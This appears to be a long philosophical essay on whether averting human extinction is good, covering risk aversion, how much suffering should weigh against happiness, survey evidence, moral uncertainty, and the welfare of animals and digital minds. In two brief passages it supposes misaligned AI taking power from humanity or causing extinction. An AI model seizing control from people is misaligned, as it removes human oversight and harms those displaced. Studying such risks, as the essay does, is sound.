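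Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk conflicts with maximising total welfare. Pettigrew illustrates the objection in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) with two cautious people, Asa and Bea. They can have 2 units of welfare each for certain, or a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble always produces the larger total, so anyone who maximises total welfare must overrule them. Pettigrew answers that only the choice of an attitude to risk has to be justified to them, since total welfare is already fixed as the goal. Mogensen replies that if only good outcomes matter, we have no obligation to choose an attitude that others can accept.

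Mogensen's alternative is to evaluate the prospect for each person using that person's own attitude to risk, then add up the results. This fails for the long-term future because most of the people would exist in only some of the outcomes, and a person has no level of welfare in a world where they never exist.

Future people create a further difficulty, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh derive from Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, the observation that our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because caution favours the certain satisfactory life and love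 of risk favours the gamble.

One could instead judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would live if it were chosen. But a parent might then have to raise a child in a slightly worse place because people who grow up there become fond of risk and so rate their own uncertain prospects more highly. Pettigrew answers that we should at least be cautious if every population that might exist would be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold, and add that the puzzle returns if the possible populations are cautious to different degrees.

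These objections do not affect the first route, on which people apply their own caution. Pettigrew does not advocate extinction, but presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving or securing the long-term future should be a top priority. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the theory of value or the ethics behind longtermism, but Pettigrew remains agnostic and hopes that nobody will redirect their donations because of the argument.

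### Reducing the bad futures directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that a risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Such a person could work to prevent things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. At every level of risk aversion, shifting probability from a miserable future to a mediocre or happy one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction.

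The model's numbers support them. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, but this lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, because nearly all the probability it removes comes from the mediocre future. At k = 1.5, moving the same one in a trillion directly from the miserable future to the mediocre one would do about 1.7 times as much good.

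Someone might reply that the causes of misery are hard to eliminate for good and could return at any time over a billion years, whereas extinction is final. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that the peaceful extinction in the model is not a real option. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children. Violent or reckless attempts to cause extinction could easily fail and leave the survivors worse off, so they would also raise the risk of a miserable future. For instance, an advanced AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

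This is a strong reason not to hasten extinction, but it doesn't restore the case for preventing it. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is still worse than doing nothing if all it does is keep humanity alive. To offset that harm, though, the fund would only have to lower the probability of the miserable future by about six millionths of its present level.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that Buchak's rule also weakens one argument for delay, which is that survivors could learn more and prevent disasters elsewhere. In their example, there is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias (worth 100 each) and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias (worth −100 each). Humanity can die out now and let a civilisation arise on another planet, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it prevent that civilisation before dying out itself. With k = 2, a civilisation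 on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious person would rather prevent it. Yet waiting scores −15.5, much worse than the −2 for dying out now, because the chance of stopping the other civilisation adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Following the rule therefore means giving up the chance to prevent an unacceptable risk, which makes the rule hard to trust with a decision about extinction.

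## How much suffering should count against happiness

Pettigrew's donor is cautious about risk, but even a risk-neutral person can assign negative value to a future in which nearly everyone is happy, if they weight suffering heavily enough against happiness.

Suppose that a share s of all future life-years is miserable, with a welfare of −1, and that the rest are good, with a welfare of 1. If the suffering weight is k, the average value of a year is

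(1 − s) − k × s.

The average is zero when k equals (1 − s)/s, which is the number of good years for every miserable one.

| Share of miserable years | Break-even weight | Average value at k = 1 | At k = 10 | At k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.5 | −1.75 | −24.25 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 |

People can disagree a lot about k and still agree on whether the future is good or bad. If 1% of years are miserable, someone with a k of 50 values the future half as much as someone with a k of 1, but both want to secure it. MacAskill arrives at values of k from 4 to 10. The future is bad only if more than 20% of its years are miserable when k is 4, or more than about 9% when k is 10.

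The share s is an average over possible futures, so a small chance of a terrible one can account for most of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 0.1% of years will be miserable and a 10% chance that 10% will be, and the future is the same size either way. The break-even weight is then about 91, compared with 999 if the good future were certain and 9 if the bad one were.

In *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause prioritization*, Althaus proposes that people estimate how much weight they give suffering relative to happiness, and what ratio of good to bad they expect in the future, before choosing between work to prevent extinction and work to make the future less bad.

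### Intensity

A miserable year may be much worse than a good year is good. If its suffering is i times as intense as the happiness of a good year, the break-even weight becomes (1 − s)/(s × i). If 1% of years are miserable and their suffering is 100 times as intense, the break-even weight drops from 99 to 0.99, so even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would judge the future slightly bad. If the happiness of good years were also 100 times as intense, the break-even weight would return to 99.

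Nobody knows how to measure intensity and moral weight separately. A person who refuses a minute of torture in exchange for a day of bliss may think that torture is thousands of times as intense as bliss, or that suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness. The distinction doesn't affect whether the future is good or bad overall, because only the product k × i enters the sum.

Althaus doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a statement such as "suffering matters ten times as much" means little unless it specifies what is being traded. In Althaus's example, Anna would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for just an hour of it, so no single weight describes her views. A more realistic model would let the weight k rise with the intensity of suffering, perhaps from about 1 for a headache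 to thousands for torture.

### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. (The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) Such suffering has effectively infinite weight, so the break-even share is zero.

Lexical views differ on which suffering happiness cannot outweigh. Knutsson holds that positive welfare can never counterbalance suffering, and even that positive welfare does not exist, so the best possible population is zero. *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes the view of the philosopher Clark Wolf, who accepts that happiness is good in itself but denies that it cancels suffering. More moderate versions hold that pleasures can outweigh ordinary pains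 but not extreme suffering.

Someone with a moderate lexical view can still favour preventing extinction if they set the threshold of suffering so high that probably nobody will cross it, or if they expect something worse to take humanity's place. Otherwise, on this view, a future in which even a few people cross the threshold is worse than no future at all.

A view that treats no suffering as beyond compensation can also behave like a lexical one when the future is large. DiGiovanni mentions views on which each additional happy life adds less value than the last, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the first. Suppose happy years can add at most 10^13 units of value in total, and 1% of years are miserable. A future of 10^12 life-years is then clearly good, because the happy years are worth up to 10^12 units and the miserable ones subtract 10^10. In the running example, with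 10^16 life-years, the miserable years subtract 10^14 units and outweigh all the happiness, even at k = 1.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

DiGiovanni's main argument for a lexical view uses a comparison by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In one world, everybody is very happy and nobody suffers. In another, more people than that live in pure agony, and a vast number have lives barely worth living. On the total view, the second world is better if it contains enough barely good lives. Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

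Suppose the first world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 1, while the second has 100 billion people at −1 and everyone else at 0.001. If suffering and happiness count equally, the second world is better once it contains more than 110 trillion of the barely good lives. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much, the number needed is about 100 quadrillion. A higher weight only increases the number of these lives required, so DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has a reason to reject every finite weight.

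To rule out the conclusion, DiGiovanni proposes the principle that a world where everyone has a wonderful life and nobody suffers is never worse than one containing any number of people whose lives are pure agony, whoever else lives there. DiGiovanni then argues that the expected future may be a milder form of Arrhenius's second world, with an astronomical number of miserable lives among many more that are neutral or happy.

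The principle compares a mixed world with a perfect one, whereas extinction leaves an empty one. But anyone who accepts the principle and adds up the value of lives must also conclude that a mixed world is no better than an empty one. If it had any positive value, enough copies of it would have a higher total than the perfect world, which the principle rules out. Someone who doesn't add up value this way could accept the principle and still think a mixed future is better than none.

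Part of the reaction to Arrhenius's second world may also come from the barely good lives in it. Many people dislike the idea that enough barely good lives could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni concedes that the argument may trouble these people less if the compensating lives contain great happiness. Optimists hope for futures of this kind, so the Very Repugnant Conclusion is a better objection to the total view as a complete theory than to the judgement that a mostly wonderful future would be good.

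### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical view from two premises that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say 10 billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that adding any number of happy lives to a world makes it worse overall if enough slightly bad lives are added with them.

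Mogensen also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, we could repeat the exchange 10 billion times and conclude that 10 billion tortured lives are no worse than 10 trillion slightly bad ones. That contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

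For any number of happy lives, the second premise implies that some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. A single tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it also outweighs the happy lives, however many there are and however good they are.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since at least one more tortured life is almost certain if humanity survives. Mogensen offers two ways to weaken this implication. The threshold for a tortured life might be extraordinarily high. There could also be separate reasons to preserve humanity, because a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what people ought to do.

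Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little. The argument then shows only that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. With that many, the expected number of tortured lives is below 10 billion only if each person's chance of such a life is below one in a billion billion. In the running example, with lives of 80 years, the chance would have to be below about one in 12,500.

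Anyone who adds up welfare and gives suffering a finite weight already rejects the first of the two main premises. If a tortured life counts as −100 and a slightly bad one as −0.01, then 10,000 slightly bad lives are as bad as one tortured life, and 100 trillion slightly bad lives are as bad as 10 billion tortured ones. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, though some see nothing repugnant in it.

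One can reject the second premise by claiming that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. In one theory that Mogensen discusses, each life has a score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods, which matters only if the deep scores are tied. A slightly bad life scores zero for deep goods, so no number of such lives can outweigh one with a positive score. A tortured life would presumably have a negative score for deep goods, which enough excellent lives could make up for.

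Mogensen suggests that people who cannot accept the implications for extinction have a reason to give up one of the premises. This is a fair way to test a theory, but it doesn't help settle whether preventing extinction is good. Someone who chooses a weight for suffering because it makes survival good cannot then cite that weight as evidence that survival is good.

Defenders of lexical views often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens leave when they learn about it, and many readers sympathise. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the way the city uses the child. If the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness did not depend on the child's misery, Mogensen would no longer feel that the misery outweighed the happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite intuition about a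 similar case.

### Objections to very high weights

Because suffering varies gradually in intensity, it is hard to say where it becomes impossible to outweigh. Suppose one person has a pain with an intensity of 100. It seems worse for ten people to have a pain 10% less intense for the same length of time, and worse still for a hundred people to have one 10% less intense again. After 44 steps, 10^44 people have a pain with an intensity of about 1. If each step makes things worse, their combined mild pain is worse than the original agony. Someone who denies this must say that at some step, the slightly milder pain would not be worse than the pain in the step before, however many people had it.

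The problem is harder when outcomes are uncertain. A comment on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether anyone would choose ten years of annoying pain over a 10^−100 chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. A lexical view seems to require that choice if it treats probabilities in the usual way and counts even a moment of excruciating pain as worse than any amount of milder pain.

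DiGiovanni replies that ordinary expected value reasoning has a similar problem. It favors trading a chance of something good for a slightly smaller chance of something far better, again and again, until you have given up a near-certain good for an almost impossible one. Most people refuse at some point in that sequence too. This is a fair reply to critics who use expected value themselves, but it doesn't explain where the threshold for suffering lies. Neither problem counts against a finite weight, even one of 1,000 or a million.

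Critics also say that high weights on suffering come from a failure to grasp large numbers. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) mentions a well-known study in which people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If people can't imagine the difference between a billion happy lives and a quadrillion, their horror at the Very Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence against it.

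An experiment by Caviola and colleagues suggests that this failure may be worse for happiness than for unhappiness. Participants compared 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness with a larger population at half that level. Raising the larger population from a million to a billion hardly changed their answers. When everyone was unhappy instead, the same increase made participants slightly more reluctant to choose the larger population. Critics can take this as a bias against large amounts of happiness, but it also fits the view that additional happy lives really do add less and less value.

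Everyday behaviour is also evidence against giving suffering infinite weight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues that people rightly accept small risks of terrible things for modest benefits. Someone might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a day of torture for a minute of enjoyment. If they have judged the trade correctly, a day of torture is at most about 700,000 times as bad as a day of such enjoyment is good. That rules out an infinite weight but not a very high one. They may have judged it wrongly, though, because people rarely calculate such risks and someone who feels comfortable may underestimate how bad torture would be.

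DiGiovanni adds that many of the pleasures people suffer for are also ways to avoid suffering. A meal ends hunger, and company relieves loneliness. When people accept pain for such things, they may partly be trading one kind of suffering for another, so the choice reveals little about what happiness is worth in itself.

### What people say in surveys

Caviola and colleagues asked Americans online what percentage of a world's 1,000 people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists. In their first study, with 474 participants, the happy people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants gave nearly the same answer when each life contained both kinds of experience, so they did not seem to mind whether the happiness went to the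 same people who suffered.

A second study, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to 100 (the greatest bliss). In a third study, 278 participants considered mild good and bad experiences and accepted that the two were exactly equal in intensity.

| Happiness and suffering compared | Average share of happiness required | Happiness per unit of suffering, by people or time |
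|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture, in different people | 76% | 3.1 |
| Falling in love and torture, within each life | 75% | 3.0 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, on the scale | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering, on the scale | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering, on the scale | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering, on the scale | 65% | 1.8 |
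| Equally intense mild experiences, in different people | 62% | 1.6 |
| Equally intense mild experiences, within each life | 60% | 1.5 |

The third study comes closest to measuring the suffering weight. The average answer implies a weight of about 1.5, but the most common answer, 51%, implies a weight of almost exactly 1. With a weight of 1.5, a future is good unless at least 40% of its years are miserable.

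The second study suggests that participants were not multiplying numbers of people by intensity. If mild means 1 on the scale and extreme means 100, a person who weighs suffering and happiness equally should require only 1% happy people when the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, and 99% when the intensities are reversed. Participants' average answers were 62% and 82%, which imply that suffering counts about 160 times as much as happiness in the first case and 0.05 times as much in the second, so the answers cannot both reflect a single view about how much suffering matters.

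Averages also don't show how many people give suffering a very high weight. If half the participants answered 51% and half answered 99%, the average would be 75%, or a ratio of three to one. Yet half of them would give suffering a weight of 99, so a future with 1% miserable years would have no value by their weighting.

The wording of the question matters too. In another of the studies, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and judged whether adding one person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 meant no change, adding a blissful person scored 5.06 and adding a miserable one scored 3.08. The two effects were about equally strong, so the extra weight on suffering did not appear here. But Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when people were asked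 about pressing a button to create a new world, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

Pressing a button may make people feel responsible for the victims. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which all 14 participants refused to give one person a minute of intense pain in order to give another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. The least pleasure anyone said would be enough was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. The sample was tiny, and the question mixes the value of the experiences with the wrongness of hurting someone.

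Preventing extinction resembles both kinds of question, because it preserves an existing world and allows a much larger one to exist. If suffering counts 3 times as much as happiness, the future would be good unless at least a quarter of it were miserable, but at 100 times as much, just 1% would make it bad. The surveys therefore support giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but they do not identify a ratio that would settle whether the future is good or bad.

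Reviewers for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers, were similarly cautious about the research. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical intuitions*, Stijn Bruers expressed weak confidence that people judge the addition of happy and unhappy people symmetrically, and expected the result to depend on the options available. Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

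### Uncertainty about the weight

People who can't decide on a weight might give each possible weight a probability and take the average, as they would with uncertain facts. Suppose that 1% of future years are miserable, and that someone is 90% confident in a weight of 1 and 10% confident in a weight of 1,000. With a weight of 1, the average year is worth 0.98. To include the other view in the average, they must first decide how its units of value compare with those of the first.

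If they assume that a good year is worth 1 on both views, then on the second view a miserable year is worth −1,000 and the average year −9.01. If they instead assume that a miserable year is worth −1 on both views, then on the second view a good year is worth only 0.001 and the average year about −0.009.

| What the two views share | Average year, weight of 1 | Average year, weight of 1,000 | Combined value at 90% and 10% | Confidence in the high weight at which the sign changes |
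|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a good year | 0.98 | −9.01 | −0.019 | 9.8% |
| The value of a miserable year | 0.98 | −0.009 | 0.88 | 99.1% |

In the running example, preventing extinction does harm equivalent to about 2×10^11 good life-years if the two moral views share a unit of happiness, but does good worth about 9×10^12 if they share a unit of suffering. The facts, the views and the person's confidence in them are the same in both calculations. Averaging the views gives an overall suffering weight of about 101 in the first case, just above the break-even weight of 99, and only 1.11 in the second.

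Neither view determines which unit is right. Multiplying every value in a moral theory by 1,000 leaves its ranking of actions unchanged, so "suffering matters 1,000 times more than usual" and "happiness matters 1,000 times less than usual" describe the same theory and differ only when someone compares it with another. Uncertainty about facts doesn't cause this problem, because a person unsure whether 1% or 5% of years will be miserable can measure both possibilities in the unit of their own moral view.

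Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty with Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies painfully of cancer at 23. On a traditional utilitarian view, Jim's happiness is worth 10 and his suffering −1. On a view that gives suffering more weight, his suffering matters ten times as much as his happiness, which one can write as 10 and −100 or as 0.1 and −1. Someone who gives each view a 50% probability gets an expected value of −40.5 with the first pair and about 4 with the second. The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes of money, in which a similar calculation seems to show that you should always swap the envelope you hold for the other.

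Tomasik thinks that no unit is correct. Starting from experiences that people know directly would not settle the unit for the suffering weight, because people know both pleasure and pain directly and would still have to choose which to hold fixed. Some researchers start from such experiences when they compare different animals, an approach that *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* examines.

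Another option is to rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake. In the example, this works like a vote, with 90% for preventing extinction and 10% against. Rescaling avoids favouring either unit, but it assumes that neither view can have more at stake than the other. People who give suffering a very high weight may reject that assumption.

MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that moral uncertainty is a reason to give suffering more weight than happiness, because some reasonable views do so and none gives suffering less. Their argument supports a weight above 1, but whether that weight is 1.11 or 101 still depends on the choice of unit.

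The enormous size of the future does not decide the matter either. Greaves and Ord argue that the total view tends to dominate such averages, because the value it assigns to a future grows without limit as the population grows. DiGiovanni points out that views that add up welfare but give suffering more weight share this property. Doubling the population in the example doubles the value of the future on both views and leaves the sign of the average unchanged.

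Tomasik prefers to treat the competing views as factions in a parliament that divide a person's resources and bargain over how to use them. A faction with 10% of the seats would get some of what it wants even if the other faction is certain that preventing extinction is good. The factions can reach an agreement without a common unit of value, but their agreement therefore does not assign a value to the future.

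## Whether animals and digital minds tip the balance

The share of miserable years in a forecast depends on whose years the forecast includes. A future in which nearly every human lives well could still be bad overall, even with a suffering weight of 1, if it contains enough animals or digital minds with bad lives. Adding up the welfare of such different beings requires deciding how much a year of an insect's life counts compared with a year of a human's.

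### Weighting animals by their neurons

Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like today's that spreads to other planets with its farmed and wild animals. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the expected value was positive because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of that number, it was negative because suffering wild animals dominated instead.

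The number of neurons is a rough proxy for how much a being can feel. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 221 million, so by this measure a chicken has about 1/390 of a human's moral weight. Using the square root of the neuron count raises this to about 1/20, which some people find closer to their intuitions. The change is much larger for insects, with a termite of 100,000 neurons going from about a millionth of a human's weight to about a thousandth.

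Suppose the future contains 100,000 insects of this size for every human. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo (2025) assumes that an average year is worth 0.885 for a human and −0.25 for a wild insect, where 1 is a fully happy year for that kind of being. The table applies these values to one human and 100,000 insects.

| Weight based on | Weight of one insect (human = 1) | Weight of 100,000 insects | Insects' welfare | Total with one human |
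|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 0.0000012 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Square root of that number | 0.0011 | 108 | −27 | −26 |
| That number to the power of 0.19 | 0.075 | 7,500 | −1,900 | −1,900 |

With the plain neuron count, the total stays positive up to about 3 million insects per human. With the square root, the limit is about 3,300.

Both limits are far below the present ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. On the example's assumptions, even if insects are weighted by plain neuron count, the future is good only if they become at least 30 times rarer relative to humans or their lives improve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect animals to become rarer relative to humans, but they have little confidence in the size of that change, or in their inputs for the moral weight of insects, the welfare of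 humans and insects, and the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives. They say different values could flip the sign again.

Grilo calculates that the ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes (tiny worms) living in the soil today together have about 250 times as many neurons as all humans. If their lives are worth −0.25 on average, their suffering outweighs human happiness by about 70 to 1, even when weighted simply by neuron count.

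Two-thirds of those neurons belong to nematodes, which have only a few hundred each, and a commenter on the essay doubted that such a small system could feel anything. Grilo cites research showing that nematodes can learn and that morphine affects how quickly they react to heat. The result would hold even without nematodes, because ants and termites alone would outweigh humans by about nine to one.

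Neither the neuron count nor its square root has much scientific support. Grilo quotes Adam Shriver's report for Rethink Priorities, which found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict capacities relevant to welfare. Rethink Priorities has estimated how much different animals can feel, using neuron counts and other evidence. Grilo found that raising the neuron count to the power of 0.19 reproduces these estimates fairly well. This gives small animals even more weight than the square root does, as the last row of the table shows. But the estimates don't cover animals with fewer neurons than shrimps, which have about 86,000, so the formula may fail for much simpler animals.

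### The welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals today

The evidence about whether lives are good is best for humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite surveys in which more than half of people in nearly every country call themselves very happy or rather happy, and in which many more people remember feeling enjoyment or love than pain or depression. They note that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. The rate is 10 to 25 times higher among people with depression, so it varies with how well life is going. But the low overall rate is still weak evidence that most lives are good, since people whose lives are bad may have other reasons to go on living.

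Grilo estimates that farms hold about 27 billion chickens, 223 billion fish and 230 billion shrimps at any time, compared with 8 billion humans. Most land animals on farms have reliable food and water, and breeding has made domesticated animals calmer than wild ones. But many pigs and hens can barely move for weeks at a time, and chickens bred for meat may be in pain for the last two weeks of their lives because their joints can't support their weight.

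Experts disagree about which of these lives are worse than nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the book *Compassion, by the Pound*, which rates the lives of pigs and caged hens as bad but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and meat chickens as good. Grilo agrees about cattle but values a year of a meat chicken's life at −2.27, more than twice as bad as a fully happy year would be good.

How bad farming is depends heavily on how animals are weighted against humans. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports MacAskill's calculation that humans have about thirty times as many neurons as all farmed animals. On Grilo's figures, which leave out pigs, sheep and goats, the suffering on farms cancels about 4% of human welfare if animals are weighted by neuron count, but is about 2.5 times as large as all human welfare if they are weighted by the square root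 of neuron count. Someone who uses square roots could therefore think that humans and their farms do more harm than good today, even leaving wild animals aside.

Much less is known about wild animals. Most are small, and many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost at once. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from these early deaths that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. A later correction to Ng's model left the question open.

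The disagreement is largely about what the young feel before they die. Suppose a fish has 10,000 offspring, of which two survive and enjoy three years each. That makes 2,190 good days. If each of the others suffers for an hour, as intensely as the survivors enjoy their lives, that makes about 417 bad days, and the family's welfare is clearly positive. If each suffers for a day, there are 9,998 bad days, and the family's welfare is strongly negative. If newly hatched fish feel nothing, their deaths don't count. The adults' lives are also hard to judge, because they include eating, mating and company as well as hunger, parasites and predators.

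Grilo's value of −0.25 for soil animals is a guess, and Grilo is very uncertain whether their lives are good or bad. Changing the value to +0.25 would make the present world overwhelmingly good by the same calculation.

### Whether the present is a guide to the far future

Even a reliable total for the present would not determine the value of averting extinction. Wild animals on Earth would mostly outlive humanity, so they affect that value only if people change their numbers or how they live. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that the answer depends on how one extrapolates the human trajectory.

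So far, people have reduced the number of wild animals by taking over their habitats. Space settlers might increase it by spreading wildlife to other planets, and Tomasik notes that some people consider it a moral duty to seed the galaxy with life. Even a one-in-100,000 chance that settlers fill a million planets with as much wildlife each as Earth has now would add, in expectation, ten times as many wild animals as exist today.

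The trend in farming is also uncertain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect farmed animals to become rarer, but they note that meat consumption per person has been growing for more than 50 years.

They doubt that extrapolation works at all over such periods, since it uses 200 years of industrial history to predict up to 500 million years on Earth and far longer in space. People who had tried this in the past would probably have been wrong, perhaps because they did not think animals mattered morally or did not know there was a universe to settle. Jacy, who is much less optimistic about the future, shares this doubt and adds that if anyone can reason reliably about the long-term future, the historical record matters less than the causes behind it.

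That seems right, and it suggests that present-day evidence is of limited use. The number of ants per human depends on Earth's soil and has little bearing on life around other stars. The reasons farmed animals suffer are more likely to apply there, since people could also create other beings for their usefulness and keep them as cheaply as possible.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also leave digital minds out of their extrapolation. They admit this may be too simple, because a civilisation able to travel between stars would probably be very different from ours.

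### Digital minds in a future that humans control

Digital minds could be so numerous that human and animal welfare would hardly affect the total. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites Bostrom's estimates that the future could contain at least 10^35 human lives, or at least 10^58 if digital people are possible. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the larger future would add 10^46 lives in expectation, 100 billion times the smaller estimate. Whether the future's expected value was positive or negative would then depend almost entirely on whether the average digital life was better or worse than nothing.

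Each digital mind might also have more welfare at stake than a human. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours.

Nobody knows what digital minds would feel by default. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure partly because animals escape pain as quickly as they can and prolong pleasure, so painful events tend to be shorter and have to be more intense to teach the same lesson. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit this argument to Carl Shulman. Engineers would not have to copy this feature, so digital minds might have better lives than animals. But if engineers select designs for performance, welfare might get better or worse as a result, as it has with the breeding of farm animals.

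Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible and a 50% probability that they will exist by 2050. For most of the later questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

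Respondents also rated the expected total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4. One in five respondents expected the total to be negative.

Those who expected good lives pointed out that designers could build minds to be happy, and that happier minds might be more productive or easier to sell. Training might also link success at a task with a good experience, so the minds enjoyed their work. Digital minds might also be able to change their own internal states, or ask someone to change them. Those who expected bad lives thought people might not realise the minds could feel and might treat them as tools. They also mentioned monotonous work, the lack of legal protection and suffering during training.

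Several of the hopeful reasons require people to know that they are creating a mind, and other answers in the survey cast doubt on this. The median estimate was that only 37% of digital minds would be created intentionally, although estimates ranged from almost none to almost all. Respondents also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can feel. The idea that training makes work enjoyable is more robust because it could be true even if nobody knew or cared, but there is no evidence for it yet.

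The survey is only weak evidence that digital minds will make the long-term future good. It covers a single decade, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. The rating scale doesn't measure how much welfare is at stake. A small group of minds in agony could outweigh a much larger group that is mildly content. Some respondents thought that brief but intense suffering in training might account for much of what digital minds feel.

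Jacy lists further unknowns, such as whether digital minds will be able to protect their experiences from interference, perhaps by encryption, and whether there will be many small minds or a few large ones. The second question raises the same weighting problem as insects do. Suppose a computer could run either one large mind or a million minds that are each a millionth of its size. If weight is proportional to size, the two options count equally. If it is proportional to the square root of size, the million small minds count a thousand times as much as the large one, so the same hardware could produce a thousand times as much happiness or suffering.

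## What would exist if humanity died out or lost control to AI

The value of averting extinction depends only partly on how humans, animals and digital minds will fare. The formula also includes E, the value of whatever exists if humanity does not survive. Most estimates set E to zero. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, for example, Kruus counts the people who would die but leaves out the indirect effects on other beings.

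But a planet without people would still have animals, and another civilisation might take humanity's place. Human survival adds less than the usual estimates suggest if that civilisation would be good, and more if it would be bad. If a replacement were certain to appear and would be exactly as good or as bad as the human future, F and E would cancel. The action in the running example would then be worth only the 4×10^8 life-years of people now alive, whether the future is good or bad.

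### What could take humanity's place

Most disasters that could kill every human would spare some other species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list three exceptions: cosmic catastrophes, some forms of nanotechnology, and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its builders' goals). After any other disaster, wild animals could survive on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. If their lives are bad on the whole, E is negative even without a new civilisation. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that human extinction would then be a loss, assuming that only humans could end the suffering.

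The philosopher David Pearce makes the same point to people who care only about reducing suffering. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he says that only humans or their successors have the technical ability to phase out cruelty in nature. This is a reason to keep humanity alive if people would use that ability. So far, they have done little to help wild animals beyond vaccinating them.

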